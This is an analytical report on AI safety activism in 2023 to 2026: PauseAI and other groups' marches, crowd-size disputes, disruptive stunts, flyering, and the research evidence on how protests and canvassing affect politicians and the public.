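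Volunteers have the advantage of voting in the district. A councillor from Queens may find Coxon more knowledgeable, but Coxon can't tell her how many of her constituents are worried. A volunteer therefore adds little by giving a shorter version of Coxon's speech, and is most useful when addressing a particular bill, as in "I live in your district and I want you to keep the outside validation requirement."

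### Machine-written comments

Fake comments were a problem before modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million net neutrality comments in 2017 were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people without their consent. A college student who supported net neutrality submitted more than seven million under invented names.

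Those comments were fairly easy to detect because so many repeated the same text, but language models can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a model far weaker than today's to generate 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to the federal government, where they made up more than half of all the comments received, and later withdrew them. When he asked people to tell the machine-written comments from human ones, they did no better than chance.

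Lawmakers also have difficulty telling whether a person or a language model wrote an email. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 messages to American state legislators, some written by students and some by the language model GPT-3. Legislators answered 17% of the students' messages and 15% of the model's.

For an AI safety group, this weakens the usual advice to make every message different, because varied wording no longer shows that a person made an effort. A group caught submitting machine-written comments under its members' names would also damage its credibility on the one subject it campaigns about. Detailed comments are less affected, since an agency has to answer a sound objection even if the commenter had help writing it. Testimony still requires a person to appear, in person or by video, and wait for a turn.

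## Marches, pickets and vigils

Marching is easier than testifying, which requires having something useful to say. A march follows a route, a picket stays outside one building, and a vigil is a quieter gathering. AI safety groups mostly march and picket. Their protests have drawn between two and a few hundred people, far fewer than other causes draw in London or San Francisco. Researchers have good evidence that large protests influence politicians and elections, but much less evidence about protests this small.

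### Putting on a small protest

A picket takes little preparation. PauseAI's notice for a June 2023 picket gave the address of the British government's Office for AI and a two-hour slot on a Thursday afternoon, and included a sign-up link and a press release (PauseAI, 2023). PauseAI demanded that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, implement a pause.

PauseAI now gives organisers more detailed instructions. They should pick a building that suits the demand and is easy to reach, and ideally protest on a day when something relevant is happening there. They should post about the protest two weeks ahead and again the day before, and hand out flyers near the site exactly one week before, at the same hour, because people who pass then may also pass during the protest. Journalists should get the press release and an offer of interviews 24 to 48 hours in advance. Signs should have large letters, few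 words and no swearing, which the media often won't publish. Somebody who isn't protesting should take the photographs and crop them closely so that the protest looks more crowded. The instructions also include going for drinks together afterwards.

Protest laws mostly concern the use of streets and noise. In England, organisers normally have to give the police six days' written notice of a march, but not of a stationary protest. In American cities, a picket that leaves room on the pavement usually needs no permit, while closing a street or using loudspeakers often does. PauseAI promised on its event page for the February 2026 London march that the event would be legal and that organisers would liaise with the police.

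A legal march can still annoy people. In a mocking Spectator column, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026) described the February marchers halting three lanes of traffic and trapping an ambulance for a few minutes. An incident like that reduces a group's worthiness, the first item in Tilly's WUNC.

Getting people to attend a march is harder than getting permission to hold one. PauseAI UK finds it much easier to get sign-ups for a conference or a talk than for a protest, so it schedules the two at about the same time and asks the same people to register for both. It used this method in June 2025, when PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2025* advertised a training event for volunteers that would end with the group's biggest protest so far. Stop the AI Race used another organization's event, scheduling its September 2026 march for the last day of Dreamforce, a software conference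 that had brought around 43,000 people to San Francisco, according to Africanews.

### Who a protest reaches

Whether a protest reaches a company's staff depends largely on the day of the week. The London marches of February and November 2026 and the San Francisco marches of March and July were all on Saturdays, when supporters are free but most office workers are at home. Outside Meta's London office in February, Evans saw six security guards lined up across the entrance. The Dreamforce march started at 9 a.m. on a Thursday, and the protesters called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs. More employees were presumably there to hear them, but far fewer protesters came.

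That march went on to City Hall, where the organisers hoped to speak to local lawmakers, according to KTVU. The station's later report, *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on* (2026), described the march reaching the steps but mentioned no meeting with an official. Organisers can't control which remarks reporters quote, and this report quoted Guido Reichstadter, whom Stop AI had removed the year before, as saying that "the next step is bodies in the street".

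The journalist Garrison Lovely watched PauseAI picket Microsoft in New York in May 2024 and wrote that most people ignored it, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Those who stopped were supportive, and their most common objection was that disaster was inevitable. A march of a few hundred people through a city centre is harder to ignore. During San Francisco's July march, onlookers filmed it from restaurant patios and apartment balconies, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

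A few passers-by want to talk. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer on the February march describes a lawyer in his thirties who walked alongside the stewards and asked what they wanted. He used AI to draft legal documents and admitted that it sometimes wrote better than he did. They agreed that society should start discussing the questions AI raises, though he was already worried about his job before they spoke.

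Press coverage can reach far more people than see the march, and a clear demand makes it easier for reporters to explain the protest. Financial Express (2026) described the marchers as "AI-hating" but printed Stop the AI Race's demand for a conditional pause in full. The demand also attracts some marchers. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he joined because it was specific and achievable, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

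London's February march had an equally specific demand, that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause in principle, but the crowd didn't stick to it. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), written by a first-time marcher, estimated that half the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's. Speakers attacked monopolies and nuclear-powered data centres. The marcher, who had come because of the risk of extinction, felt that the march was a generic protest against big technology companies, and would probably skip another one run jointly with a group they disliked. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was aimed at journalists, politicians and the general public, and that working with other groups had increased turnout without weakening the message much.

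Including many causes in a march may both draw more people and make its demands less clear. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators, a musician and people worried about water use, few of whom would have come to a march about superintelligence. But the reporter also found that the environment was one of the day's most prominent subjects, which probably made it harder to tell what the marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to do.

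### Counting the crowd

Estimates of the February crowd range from 100 to "thousands". Evans counted about 100 people at the opening rally. PauseAI put the march at more than 300. The first-time marcher gave a similar estimate, with 80% odds that the true number was between 200 and 500. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covered the whole day, including a discussion in a church hall afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK wrote of "thousands", far more than any other account.

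Some of these people were counting different things. Joseph Miller says PauseAI UK's figures usually give the largest number present at one time, so they leave out people who came late or left early. The February crowd was also too spread out for anyone to see all of it at once.

Crowd counts for San Francisco vary as well. Michaël Trazzi said nearly 200 people joined his march in March. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) gave the same figure, but Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported "dozens". For July, Financial Express reported about 400 people, while Hindustan Times, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported just over 200.

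News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026), Yeni Şafak and Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) all reported "hundreds" of protesters in London in November. The outlets are all Turkish, and Yeni Şafak took its interviews from Anadolu, so the estimate may have come from a single reporter.

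The table also includes PauseAI UK's first protest. Miller told a local newspaper that only he and the organiser attended (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

| Date | Place | Attendance | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | 2 | Miller, in Foot |
| 13 May 2024 | London, science and technology ministry | About 20 | ReadWrite |
| June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | "A few dozen" | Transformer |
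| | | About 75 | Trazzi, commenting on PauseAI UK's review of its year |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | About 100 at the opening rally | Evans |
| | | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| | | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug, in Transformer |
| | | "Thousands" | Extinction Rebellion UK |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco, Anthropic to xAI | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, in Financial Express |
| | | "Dozens" | Republic World |
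| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI to Google DeepMind | About 400 | Financial Express |
| | | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times |
| | | "Low hundreds" | Sloan |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI to City Hall | "Dozens" | Africanews |
| 21 November 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | "Hundreds" | Anadolu, A News, Yeni Şafak |
| November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | AFP |

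Organisers' attendance figures can reappear in news coverage of later events. When A News and Yeni Şafak covered the November march, both described the February one in a sentence that matches PauseAI's press release almost word for word, including "more than 300 people". Neither attributed the number to PauseAI, so a reader would have taken a campaign's own estimate for a reporter's.

### Whether the protests double every seven months

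PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has grown "(very) roughly" exponentially, doubling about every seven months. One of the group's two routes to success depends on this growth continuing until an AI disaster frightens the public, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause.

Trazzi, who wants PauseAI UK to get funding, challenged the figures in a comment. Turnout was about the same in November 2023 and May 2024, and surprisingly low in February 2025. More than 100 people signed up for the June 2025 protest but only about 75 came. As for the 300 people in February 2026, about half had come with Pull the Plug, so he put the number marching for a pause at 150. He summed up the record as 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, which didn't look to him like a clear doubling every seven months. (The 40 is hard to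 square with the 75 he had just given for June.)

Miller called the comments "basically valid" and said he hadn't meant people to take the seven months seriously as a specific number. He also conceded that 300 might overstate the trend, because the march was joint. But he thought 150 was too low, since many marchers supported both groups and PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug. Trazzi put PauseAI's sign-ups at 227. But a commenter on the first-time marcher's account, also going by sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one.

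The growth rate depends heavily on whose count is right. An increase from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 means turnout doubled every seven months, as PauseAI UK claims. If only 150 of the 300 count, the doubling time is about nine months. If the three-to-one guess is correct, PauseAI brought about 75 people. In that case the doubling time is fourteen months, and PauseAI's turnout had not grown since June.

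Even the June figure may overstate how many people the London group can draw on its own. The protest came at the end of a conference for about 60 volunteers from around the world, who could have made up most of the crowd of 75.

Miller said turnout was poor in February 2025 because he was busy, and that attendance is always strongly correlated with the work that goes into organising. PauseAI UK, however, expects its growth to come mainly from progress in AI. If attendance follows the organisers' effort, some of the increase since February 2025 reflects Miller's move to working on PauseAI UK nearly full-time, which he can't repeat.

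If turnout had doubled every seven months, the November march would have drawn about 700 people from a starting figure of 300, or about 360 from a starting figure of 150. The reported turnout of "hundreds" fits both, so it is too vague to test the trend. San Francisco's figures show no steady growth between March and November.

Trazzi also questioned whether a million people would march. He estimated that doubling every seven months until early 2029 would produce a protest of around 10,000, so a disaster would have to make the crowd a hundred times larger to reach a million. He gave a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of a big enough disaster and a 10% chance that the government then acts, for a combined chance of 0.5%. Miller objected that the last two are linked, because a government is fairly likely to act after a disaster that brings a million people onto the streets.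 He also put the chance of the disaster at 30%. If the government then had an even chance of acting, the total would be 7.5%, fifteen times Trazzi's estimate. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how a government would behave after a catastrophe, which can't be settled by counting protesters in a quiet year.

### What politicians notice

The most direct test of how politicians react to protests comes from Belgium. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed 269 national and regional politicians television news reports of a demonstration. The reports varied in how worthy, united, numerous and committed the protesters seemed, the four qualities in Tilly's scheme. The politicians then said how important they considered the issue, where they stood on it and what they intended to do.

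All three of the politicians' answers varied with the report they had seen. The protesters' numbers and unity had the most influence, though the politicians' existing views also mattered a great deal. The researchers measured intentions straight after the report, so nobody knows how many politicians later acted.

Wouters and Walgrave compared larger protests with smaller ones, not small protests with none, so their result is less encouraging for a group of 25 people than for one that can draw a large crowd. A politician who sees 25 people outside a ministry might conclude that hardly anybody cares. A protest of 300 would look better, but it might still seem small to a British MP, who has seen marches of hundreds of thousands.

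A small group can achieve unity more easily than a large turnout. If the Belgian result carries over, 25 people with the same demand on every sign gain more from a news report than 25 people with a dozen different complaints. The February coalition gave up some unity to draw more people, and whether that was the right choice depends on how many Pull the Plug actually brought.

The Belgian politicians were also shown the report, whereas a real protest has to get into the news first. In *Images of Protest* (1996), John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in two leading newspapers and on the television networks. They found that most demonstrations got no coverage. The best predictors of coverage were the size of the crowd and whether the media were already following the issue.

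A small group may get more coverage by choosing when to march. Only dozens of people came to the September march, but KTVU covered it both before and afterwards because AI was the main subject of the conference and of the month's news. The London march in February was much larger, but the PauseAI volunteer thought that a war with Iran and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had reduced coverage of it. A group that can gather 25 people within two days of an incident may get more attention than one that brings 300 to a march planned months earlier.

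### What the rain showed

Protests, like letters to MPs, tend to be biggest where voters were already sympathetic, so it is hard to tell whether they change an election. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott, gets round this problem by using rainfall to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. The movement held rallies in more than 500 places on 15 April 2009, and it rained on some of them. Rain keeps people at home, but among places where rain was equally likely that day, whether it rained had nothing to do with local politics.

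Rain cut attendance by about half. Where it stayed dry, the movement later had more local organisers and raised more money, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 congressional elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester produced an estimated 7 to 14 additional Republican votes. A protester has only one vote, so most of the effect must have come from other people the rallies persuaded or mobilised.

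AI groups shouldn't expect to gain nearly as many votes per protester as the Tea Party did. At that rate, 25 protesters would be worth roughly 175 to 350 votes, and 300 would be worth 2,100 to 4,200. But Tea Party protesters had a party to vote for, which most AI marchers lack. Tea Party rallies also averaged around a thousand people, got enthusiastic coverage on Fox News and took place in hundreds of districts at once, so many members of Congress could see one in their own district. London's marchers come from all over the country, and few MPs could tell how many were their constituents.

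Organisers can change where they protest. The 20 or so rallies that Stop the AI Race announced in November are closer to the Tea Party's approach than a single march past the companies' offices, but a few dozen people in each city may be too few to attract local news coverage.

The finding about organisers probably generalises best. The rallies produced organisers who kept raising money and holding meetings, and that effect depends less on television or on having a party to support. What organisers do in the last ten minutes of a march may therefore matter as much as the speeches. PauseAI's instructions for after a protest cover drinks, photographs and a social media post, but they don't tell organisers to ask each marcher to sign up for a specific next action. Its advice to local groups does recommend this for conversations with recruits.

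### What AI protests have produced so far

Nobody seems to have published a study of the effects of an AI protest. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, has come closest by studying campaign messages. In research seen by the publication Transformer, the group found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public regard AI as a threat. This might help an organiser choose speakers, but it doesn't show whether a march changes anyone's mind.

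Press coverage is the best-documented result of these protests. A march of 300 people got PauseAI into national newspapers, and even Evans, in a hostile Spectator column, told readers that some people think AI will kill them. The February march also gave PauseAI contact details for the 227 people who registered, so it could invite them to the next event even if they hadn't turned up.

It is harder to credit protests with recruitment, because September's surge in sign-ups coincided with the alarming news. Foot reported on that month's Downing Street protest and wrote that "tens of thousands" had signed up to the campaign in recent days. That is far more than PauseAI's count of new volunteers, perhaps because it includes people who joined a mailing list or signed something. PauseAI already suggests putting a QR code on posters, so organisers could easily count the recruits from each protest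 by giving each one its own code.

The companies' statements have moved closer to what the marchers want. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would support a pause if everyone else paused too, and he answered "I think so". PauseAI treated this as a victory on its page for the February march, telling supporters "one down, two to go". By July the Anthropic Institute had written that Anthropic, the second company on PauseAI's list, would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Sloan quoted that passage the day after he marched because it came so close to the marchers' demand.

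These statements are real outcomes, but it is unknown how much the marches contributed to them. Financial Express noted after the July march that the companies had not responded directly to Stop the AI Race. Hassabis was answering a reporter, and he spoke before the year's first two big marches. The Anthropic Institute published its post after protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters in March, but Anthropic's leaders had been warning about advanced AI for years. The commitment is also weaker than the one the marchers want, because it depends on verification systems that don't yet exist.

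## Art, costumes and interruptions of events

A stunt is a small action staged mainly to produce a picture or clip. Small marches rarely make the news, so a group that can bring only four people has good reason to try something stranger. AI activists have worn props, held a mock trial of a company outside its offices and interrupted conferences. Some stunts have reached far more people than took part, but it is less clear whether the attention wins support.

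### Props, a mock trial and robots

Costumes are the cheapest kind of stunt. Infotechzy's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026), a repost of MIT Technology Review's report on the February march in London, describes a woman wearing a large homemade billboard on her head that read "WHO WILL BE WHOSE TOOL?" She looked out through the Os in "TOOL". The report mentions her in its second paragraph, but the billboard had no demand on it, so a reader could enjoy it without learning what the march was for.

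A mock trial makes a more definite point because it has a defendant and a charge. On 30 June 2025, PauseAI staged one outside Google DeepMind's London office. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to test its models rigorously and disclose who else was involved in the testing. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) accuses the company of breaking that promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a testing report. A month later, Google published a short document that mentioned no outside evaluation. PauseAI wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to give dates for future safety reports, and to name the agencies and outside organisations that test each model.

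The local paper reported little of this detail. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* mentioned the broken promises but none of the three demands, and gave more space to extinction and lost jobs. The protesters were partly responsible for that emphasis. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, told the paper that things would turn out bad, "bad as in kill you and your kids". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company would continue to develop its testing and reporting, but made no new commitments.

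Two months later, Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 lawmakers had made the same complaint by signing PauseAI UK's open letter, so the trial and the letter were parts of one campaign. The volunteers who asked for signatures probably did more to get them than the trial did.

No AI group has yet become known for projections or satirical advertising. The best-known British group to use these methods is Led By Donkeys, which began in 2019 by putting politicians' past statements about Brexit on billboards. AI groups could do the same with material such as Morgan Dwyer's testimony in New York about when companies should train models. Displaying her words on a wall opposite OpenAI's office would be a more precise accusation than a slogan about extinction.

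Robots are an obvious prop for an AI protest, but opponents can use them to discredit it. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) is a hostile account of September's protests in San Francisco and Poland and at OpenAI's Bellevue office. Its headline presents the robots as a sign that the public's alarm was manufactured. A homemade billboard is less open to that charge because it looks like the work of one worried person.

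### Two interruptions by Pull the Plug

Interrupting an event gives activists an audience and a stage that someone else has paid for. In September 2023, members of the climate group Fossil Free London heckled Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, at an AI conference in London. They demanded that the government stop the Rosebank oil field (Wingate, 2023, *Michelle Donelan AI speech disrupted by climate protesters*). The regulator approved Rosebank fifteen days later.

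Stop AI's best-known interruption also had a legal purpose. In November 2025 a member of its defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in San Francisco with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Goldman notes that this made national headlines.

Pull the Plug's most successful clip came from AI Vision, a conference the design software company Canva held in London on 15 September 2026. A woman from the group interrupted an investor panel called "Why London, Why Now?", according to the Turkish report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*. She said people were afraid of hearing that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. She brought up the Hugging Face hack and asked whether anyone there had ever voted on any of this. She was still talking when security took her out. The group then posted the footage and promised more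 actions, according to Kurir's Serbian report *AI krade od ljudi*.

The clip got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post picked it up, according to the Guardian report in Formosa Deportiva. The Guardian quoted the line that the men in charge of AI were at best "completely incompetent" and at worst leading everyone into disaster.

The people in the room had little control over the AI race. Cowan's *AI Vision by Canva* advertised a day about AI and human imagination and listed speakers including a Canva co-founder, an investor and people from Amazon's cloud business. The most useful of them was Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who could at least have taken a demand for regulation back to the government.

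He would have struggled to say which demand came first. Much of the speech was about data centres, and the speaker wanted a moratorium on new ones, whereas Pull the Plug's main demand is for citizens' assemblies. In a statement posted afterwards, the group also raised surveillance by American immigration authorities and the Israeli army. The speaker also said that 500 data centres were driving two-thirds of the country into serious drought. Data centres can worsen a water shortage, but a drought on that scale comes from a lack of rain, and companies can easily rebut such an exaggeration.

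The dinner protest took place around the start of October at the Claremont hotel in London, where a senior Nvidia executive was due to address the guests. Four members went, including a former climate protester and a campaigner with experience of the anti-nuclear movement. While Emma filmed, two of them unfurled a banner in a function room and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" and the same about Palantir, a surveillance technology company. As people wrestled them out of the door, they kept shouting that they had not consented to the industry's expansion. The group posted the edited footage on Instagram, labelled "Nvidia edition".

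The Guardian didn't say how many likes this clip got, but the newspaper's story probably brought the action a larger audience than Instagram did. Srednja.hr then retold the story in Croatia, where it said nobody had yet organised a protest against AI. The Guardian story opens in the bar and mentions who was most nervous, which suggests that the reporter attended the planning meeting. If so, the group had secured press coverage before anyone unfurled the banner.

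### What the likes measure

A like shows that somebody saw a clip, but not what they liked about it. At the Canva event, they may have been responding to the points about extinction, drought, billionaires or the lack of a referendum. The total also doesn't show where they live. Many of the 153,000 people were surely outside Britain, and few will have written to anyone. If they had all lived in Britain, spread evenly over its 650 constituencies, there would have been about 235 for each MP, which would be a large number of letters if each person had written one.

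Pull the Plug had about 300 members when the Guardian wrote about it a few weeks after the speech, which gives a rough upper limit on how many people the clip recruited. If all of them had joined because of the clip, it would have recruited one member for every 510 likes. The true rate must be lower, because the group had been recruiting since January.

The number is also less remarkable by social media standards. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes a TikTok compilation about deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, that passed 2.2 million likes, about fourteen times as many. The article says people build such videos "for intensity rather than action". Pull the Plug could encourage action by ending each clip with one request.

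Likes also don't count viewers who disliked the clip. Someone who thinks the protester is a nuisance will usually scroll past, so a clip could get 153,000 likes while putting off even more people.

### What experiments found about extreme tactics

*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, measured reactions that likes don't capture. Its six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia, covered movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. They compared milder protests with extreme ones, meaning actions that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five of the six experiments, their reactions also lowered their support for the movement's central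 cause, largely regardless of their earlier views on the issue.

The later experiments also examined how this happened. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, and then identified with it less. An earlier version of the paper, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, found that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support. A group that judges its actions by the response of its existing followers could make the same mistake.

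*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) examines how extreme tactics affect other groups in the same movement, known as the radical flank effect. A radical group might make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

In two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, everyone read about one group and then about a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and, separately, its demands. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and poured animals' blood and entrails over meat trucks. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

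When the first group used radical tactics, support for the second, moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights case, and from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale in the climate case. People also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate climate group's petitions or attend its events. The first group's demands hardly affected the moderate group, so the contrast seems to come from tactics.

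These findings and those of 2020 are compatible because they mostly concern different organisations. The animal rights experiment found both effects. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24, so the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

The papers conflict on whether extreme protests reduce support for the cause itself. They did in most of the 2020 experiments, but Simpson and colleagues found no such effect. Their participants had also read about a peaceful group, which may have reminded them that the cause had respectable supporters. People who see only a news report of a blockade don't get that reminder.

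Both papers also showed the protest to everybody, and Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that this removes a radical action's main advantage, that many more people hear about it. Suppose a march raises support by two points among those who see it, and an interruption raises it by half a point but reaches ten times as many people. The interruption does more good overall. But if it lowers support by half a point, the larger audience increases the damage. Ozden's objection therefore depends on whether a disruptive protest is better than no protest, which can't be determined by comparing it with milder protests.

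AI campaigners also had less to gain from interrupting events in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier, because AI risk was already in the news after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Pull the Plug, however, was still little known, so it had more to gain from the attention.

### The dispute with PauseAI

Pull the Plug argues that people have had no say over AI and that direct action can at least make its executives listen. Emma told the Guardian that she wanted to show others they needn't feel powerless and could make tech executives uncomfortable and "get some answers". The protesters don't appear to have got any answers at the dinner. Her claim that people needn't feel powerless has better support, since she had never taken direct action before that evening.

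Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, predicts that disruption will provoke "an immune response" from society. He says it would give AI companies a "golden opportunity" to call activists criminals and turn the public against the whole movement. The Guardian quotes him just after describing a Pull the Plug member who had once glued herself to roads, so it isn't clear he would be as harsh about a speech at a conference.

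The 2020 experiments support his view of protesters gluing themselves to roads. They are much weaker evidence about a banner at a dinner, which inconveniences a few hundred people at most and damages nothing. The tactics that helped moderates in the 2022 experiments were also far more extreme than Pull the Plug's, so its interruptions may not harm or help PauseAI much.

Other AI activists have gone further. Business Insider and The Verge covered Guido Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike, but Morgan reports that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026 for blocking OpenAI's entrance, after a jury convicted her of offences that included interfering with a business, according to the SF District Attorney. Holly Elmore was on her way to lobby Congress in April when somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home. She told Goldman that she had to keep stopping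 to answer questions about the attacker.

PauseAI may lose more support because of its own demand than because of Pull the Plug's behaviour. In the animal rights experiment, demanding an end to all human use of animals lowered support for the group by 1.93 points, about twice as much as radical tactics did. A pause in AI development may strike people as much less extreme than that. Still, PauseAI combines polite tactics with a sweeping demand, while Pull the Plug does roughly the reverse, so the public may not agree on which group is the moderate one.

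PauseAI would also benefit from a contrast only if people knew that the two groups are separate. Simpson and colleagues introduced the groups in their study by name, one right after the other, and warn that this may have made a contrast more likely. With more time in between, people's view of the radicals might carry over to the moderates. Opponents can also link the groups deliberately, and PauseAI has made that easy. PauseAI UK calls its February march with Pull the Plug "a great success of coalition building", with the two groups present in equal numbers.

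## Leaflets, street stalls and conversations with strangers

Volunteers can reach people outside their movement by talking to strangers in a busy street. Leaflets are the least demanding method, because a passer-by can take one in a second without saying anything. A stall, or "tabling" in American usage, works only if people stop and talk for a minute or two. Deep canvassers talk with someone for about ten minutes, usually on that person's doorstep, and ask them to talk about their life. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on doorstep conversations but know much less about leaflets and stalls, the two methods PauseAI teaches.

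### Flyering and tabling

PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* advises volunteers to take at least 100 flyers and stay out for a couple of hours or more. The flyers may be the most expensive part of a session, since double-sided colour printing can cost around a dollar a page. PauseAI recommends the public areas of university campuses, which are busy at predictable times and where many people may have time to spare. It suggests looking at someone, holding out a flyer and asking "Can I get you a flyer?", because that sounds more like a favour than "Can I give you a flyer?" It advises against approaching people who are looking at their phones or are more than six metres away. More people refuse than accept, and some refuse because they assume the flyer promotes AI.

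Nathan Metzger, who describes himself as an introvert with high social anxiety, writes in the guide that the idea made him feel physically ill. After about an hour on the street, he felt that he knew what he was doing, and then he began to enjoy it.

PauseAI tells volunteers to inform people rather than persuade them, since many are already worried about AI and don't know what to do. If someone brings up a danger that seems minor to the volunteer, PauseAI advises agreeing and building on it. Opening with extinction can put people off. PauseAI has had more success saying that it is trying to close the gap between what experts say about AI and what most people know.

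For stalls, however, PauseAI suggests a sign that reads "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind." The sign will attract people who enjoy an argument and let everyone else avoid the stall, which saves time. But it commits volunteers to defending a position against strangers, whereas the flyering advice was to find people who already agree. PauseAI also encourages volunteers to film or livestream these conversations. The footage may reach more people than the stall does, but people are less likely to admit on camera that they are frightened or have changed their minds.

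Extinction Rebellion UK's *Guidance on creating flyers* recommends a single request, no more than six sentences, and a QR code that leads to a sign-up form. An AI safety group has to use some of those sentences to explain an unfamiliar danger, whereas a climate group can assume that readers know what climate change is. PauseAI also wants local groups to list their upcoming events.

Flyering seems to have become easier in 2026. In the Guardian report republished by Formosa Deportiva in early October, Joseph Miller called a session outside Brixton tube station in London "the easiest flyering we've ever done". Someone came up to talk every few minutes. People were worried about cognitive decline in schools and sloppy work in offices, and young people were more likely to mention AI killing everyone.

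This is one organiser's impression, and people who walk up to a PauseAI volunteer are probably more worried about AI than those who walk past. The session is a poor guide to opinion in Brixton, but it gives some idea of which subjects start a conversation. People who were thinking about schools might have lost interest if a volunteer had insisted on talking about superintelligence.

People at a music festival have more time to talk than commuters do. But they go home to different towns, so a festival stall is better for signing people up to a national mailing list than for recruiting them to a local group.

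### Ordinary campaign contact

Political campaigns provide much better evidence on whether a stranger can change someone's mind. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets and advertisements from American campaigns, and added nine studies of their own with Working America, a national canvassing organisation.

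Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they could justify was one in 175. When they added their own studies, the average effect of phone calls and doorstep visits was 0.58 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −0.50 to 1.66, so the true effect may be zero.

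Poor canvassing doesn't explain this. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. In Ohio in August 2016, it raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the gain had disappeared by election day.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels and competing arguments. Shortly before a general election, most voters know which party they support and have already heard plenty from both sides. Contact works better when voters have no party label to follow. In campaigns on ballot measures, where people vote directly on a proposal, the average effect was 3.23 points.

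A pause in AI development is more like a ballot measure than a candidate, because most voters don't yet associate it with a party. AI groups can therefore hope to do better than one in 800, but they should also expect to lose some of what they gain, as Working America did in Ohio once the campaign picked up. Few people have heard a well-funded case against a pause, so volunteers' success before such a campaign doesn't show how many converts they would keep after it.

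The same research includes a small test of leaflets. In North Carolina, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then encouraged them to take leaflets about two other races without discussing them. Support for the endorsed candidate rose by about nine points in a nonpartisan state Supreme Court election and by about four points in the race for governor, though the second rise could have been chance. A street leaflet should have less effect, because a voter who has just talked with a canvasser is more likely to read it than a commuter who took one to be polite. An earlier leaflet experiment by Jared Barton and colleagues put the effect at five points, give or take fifteen, which is too imprecise to help much.

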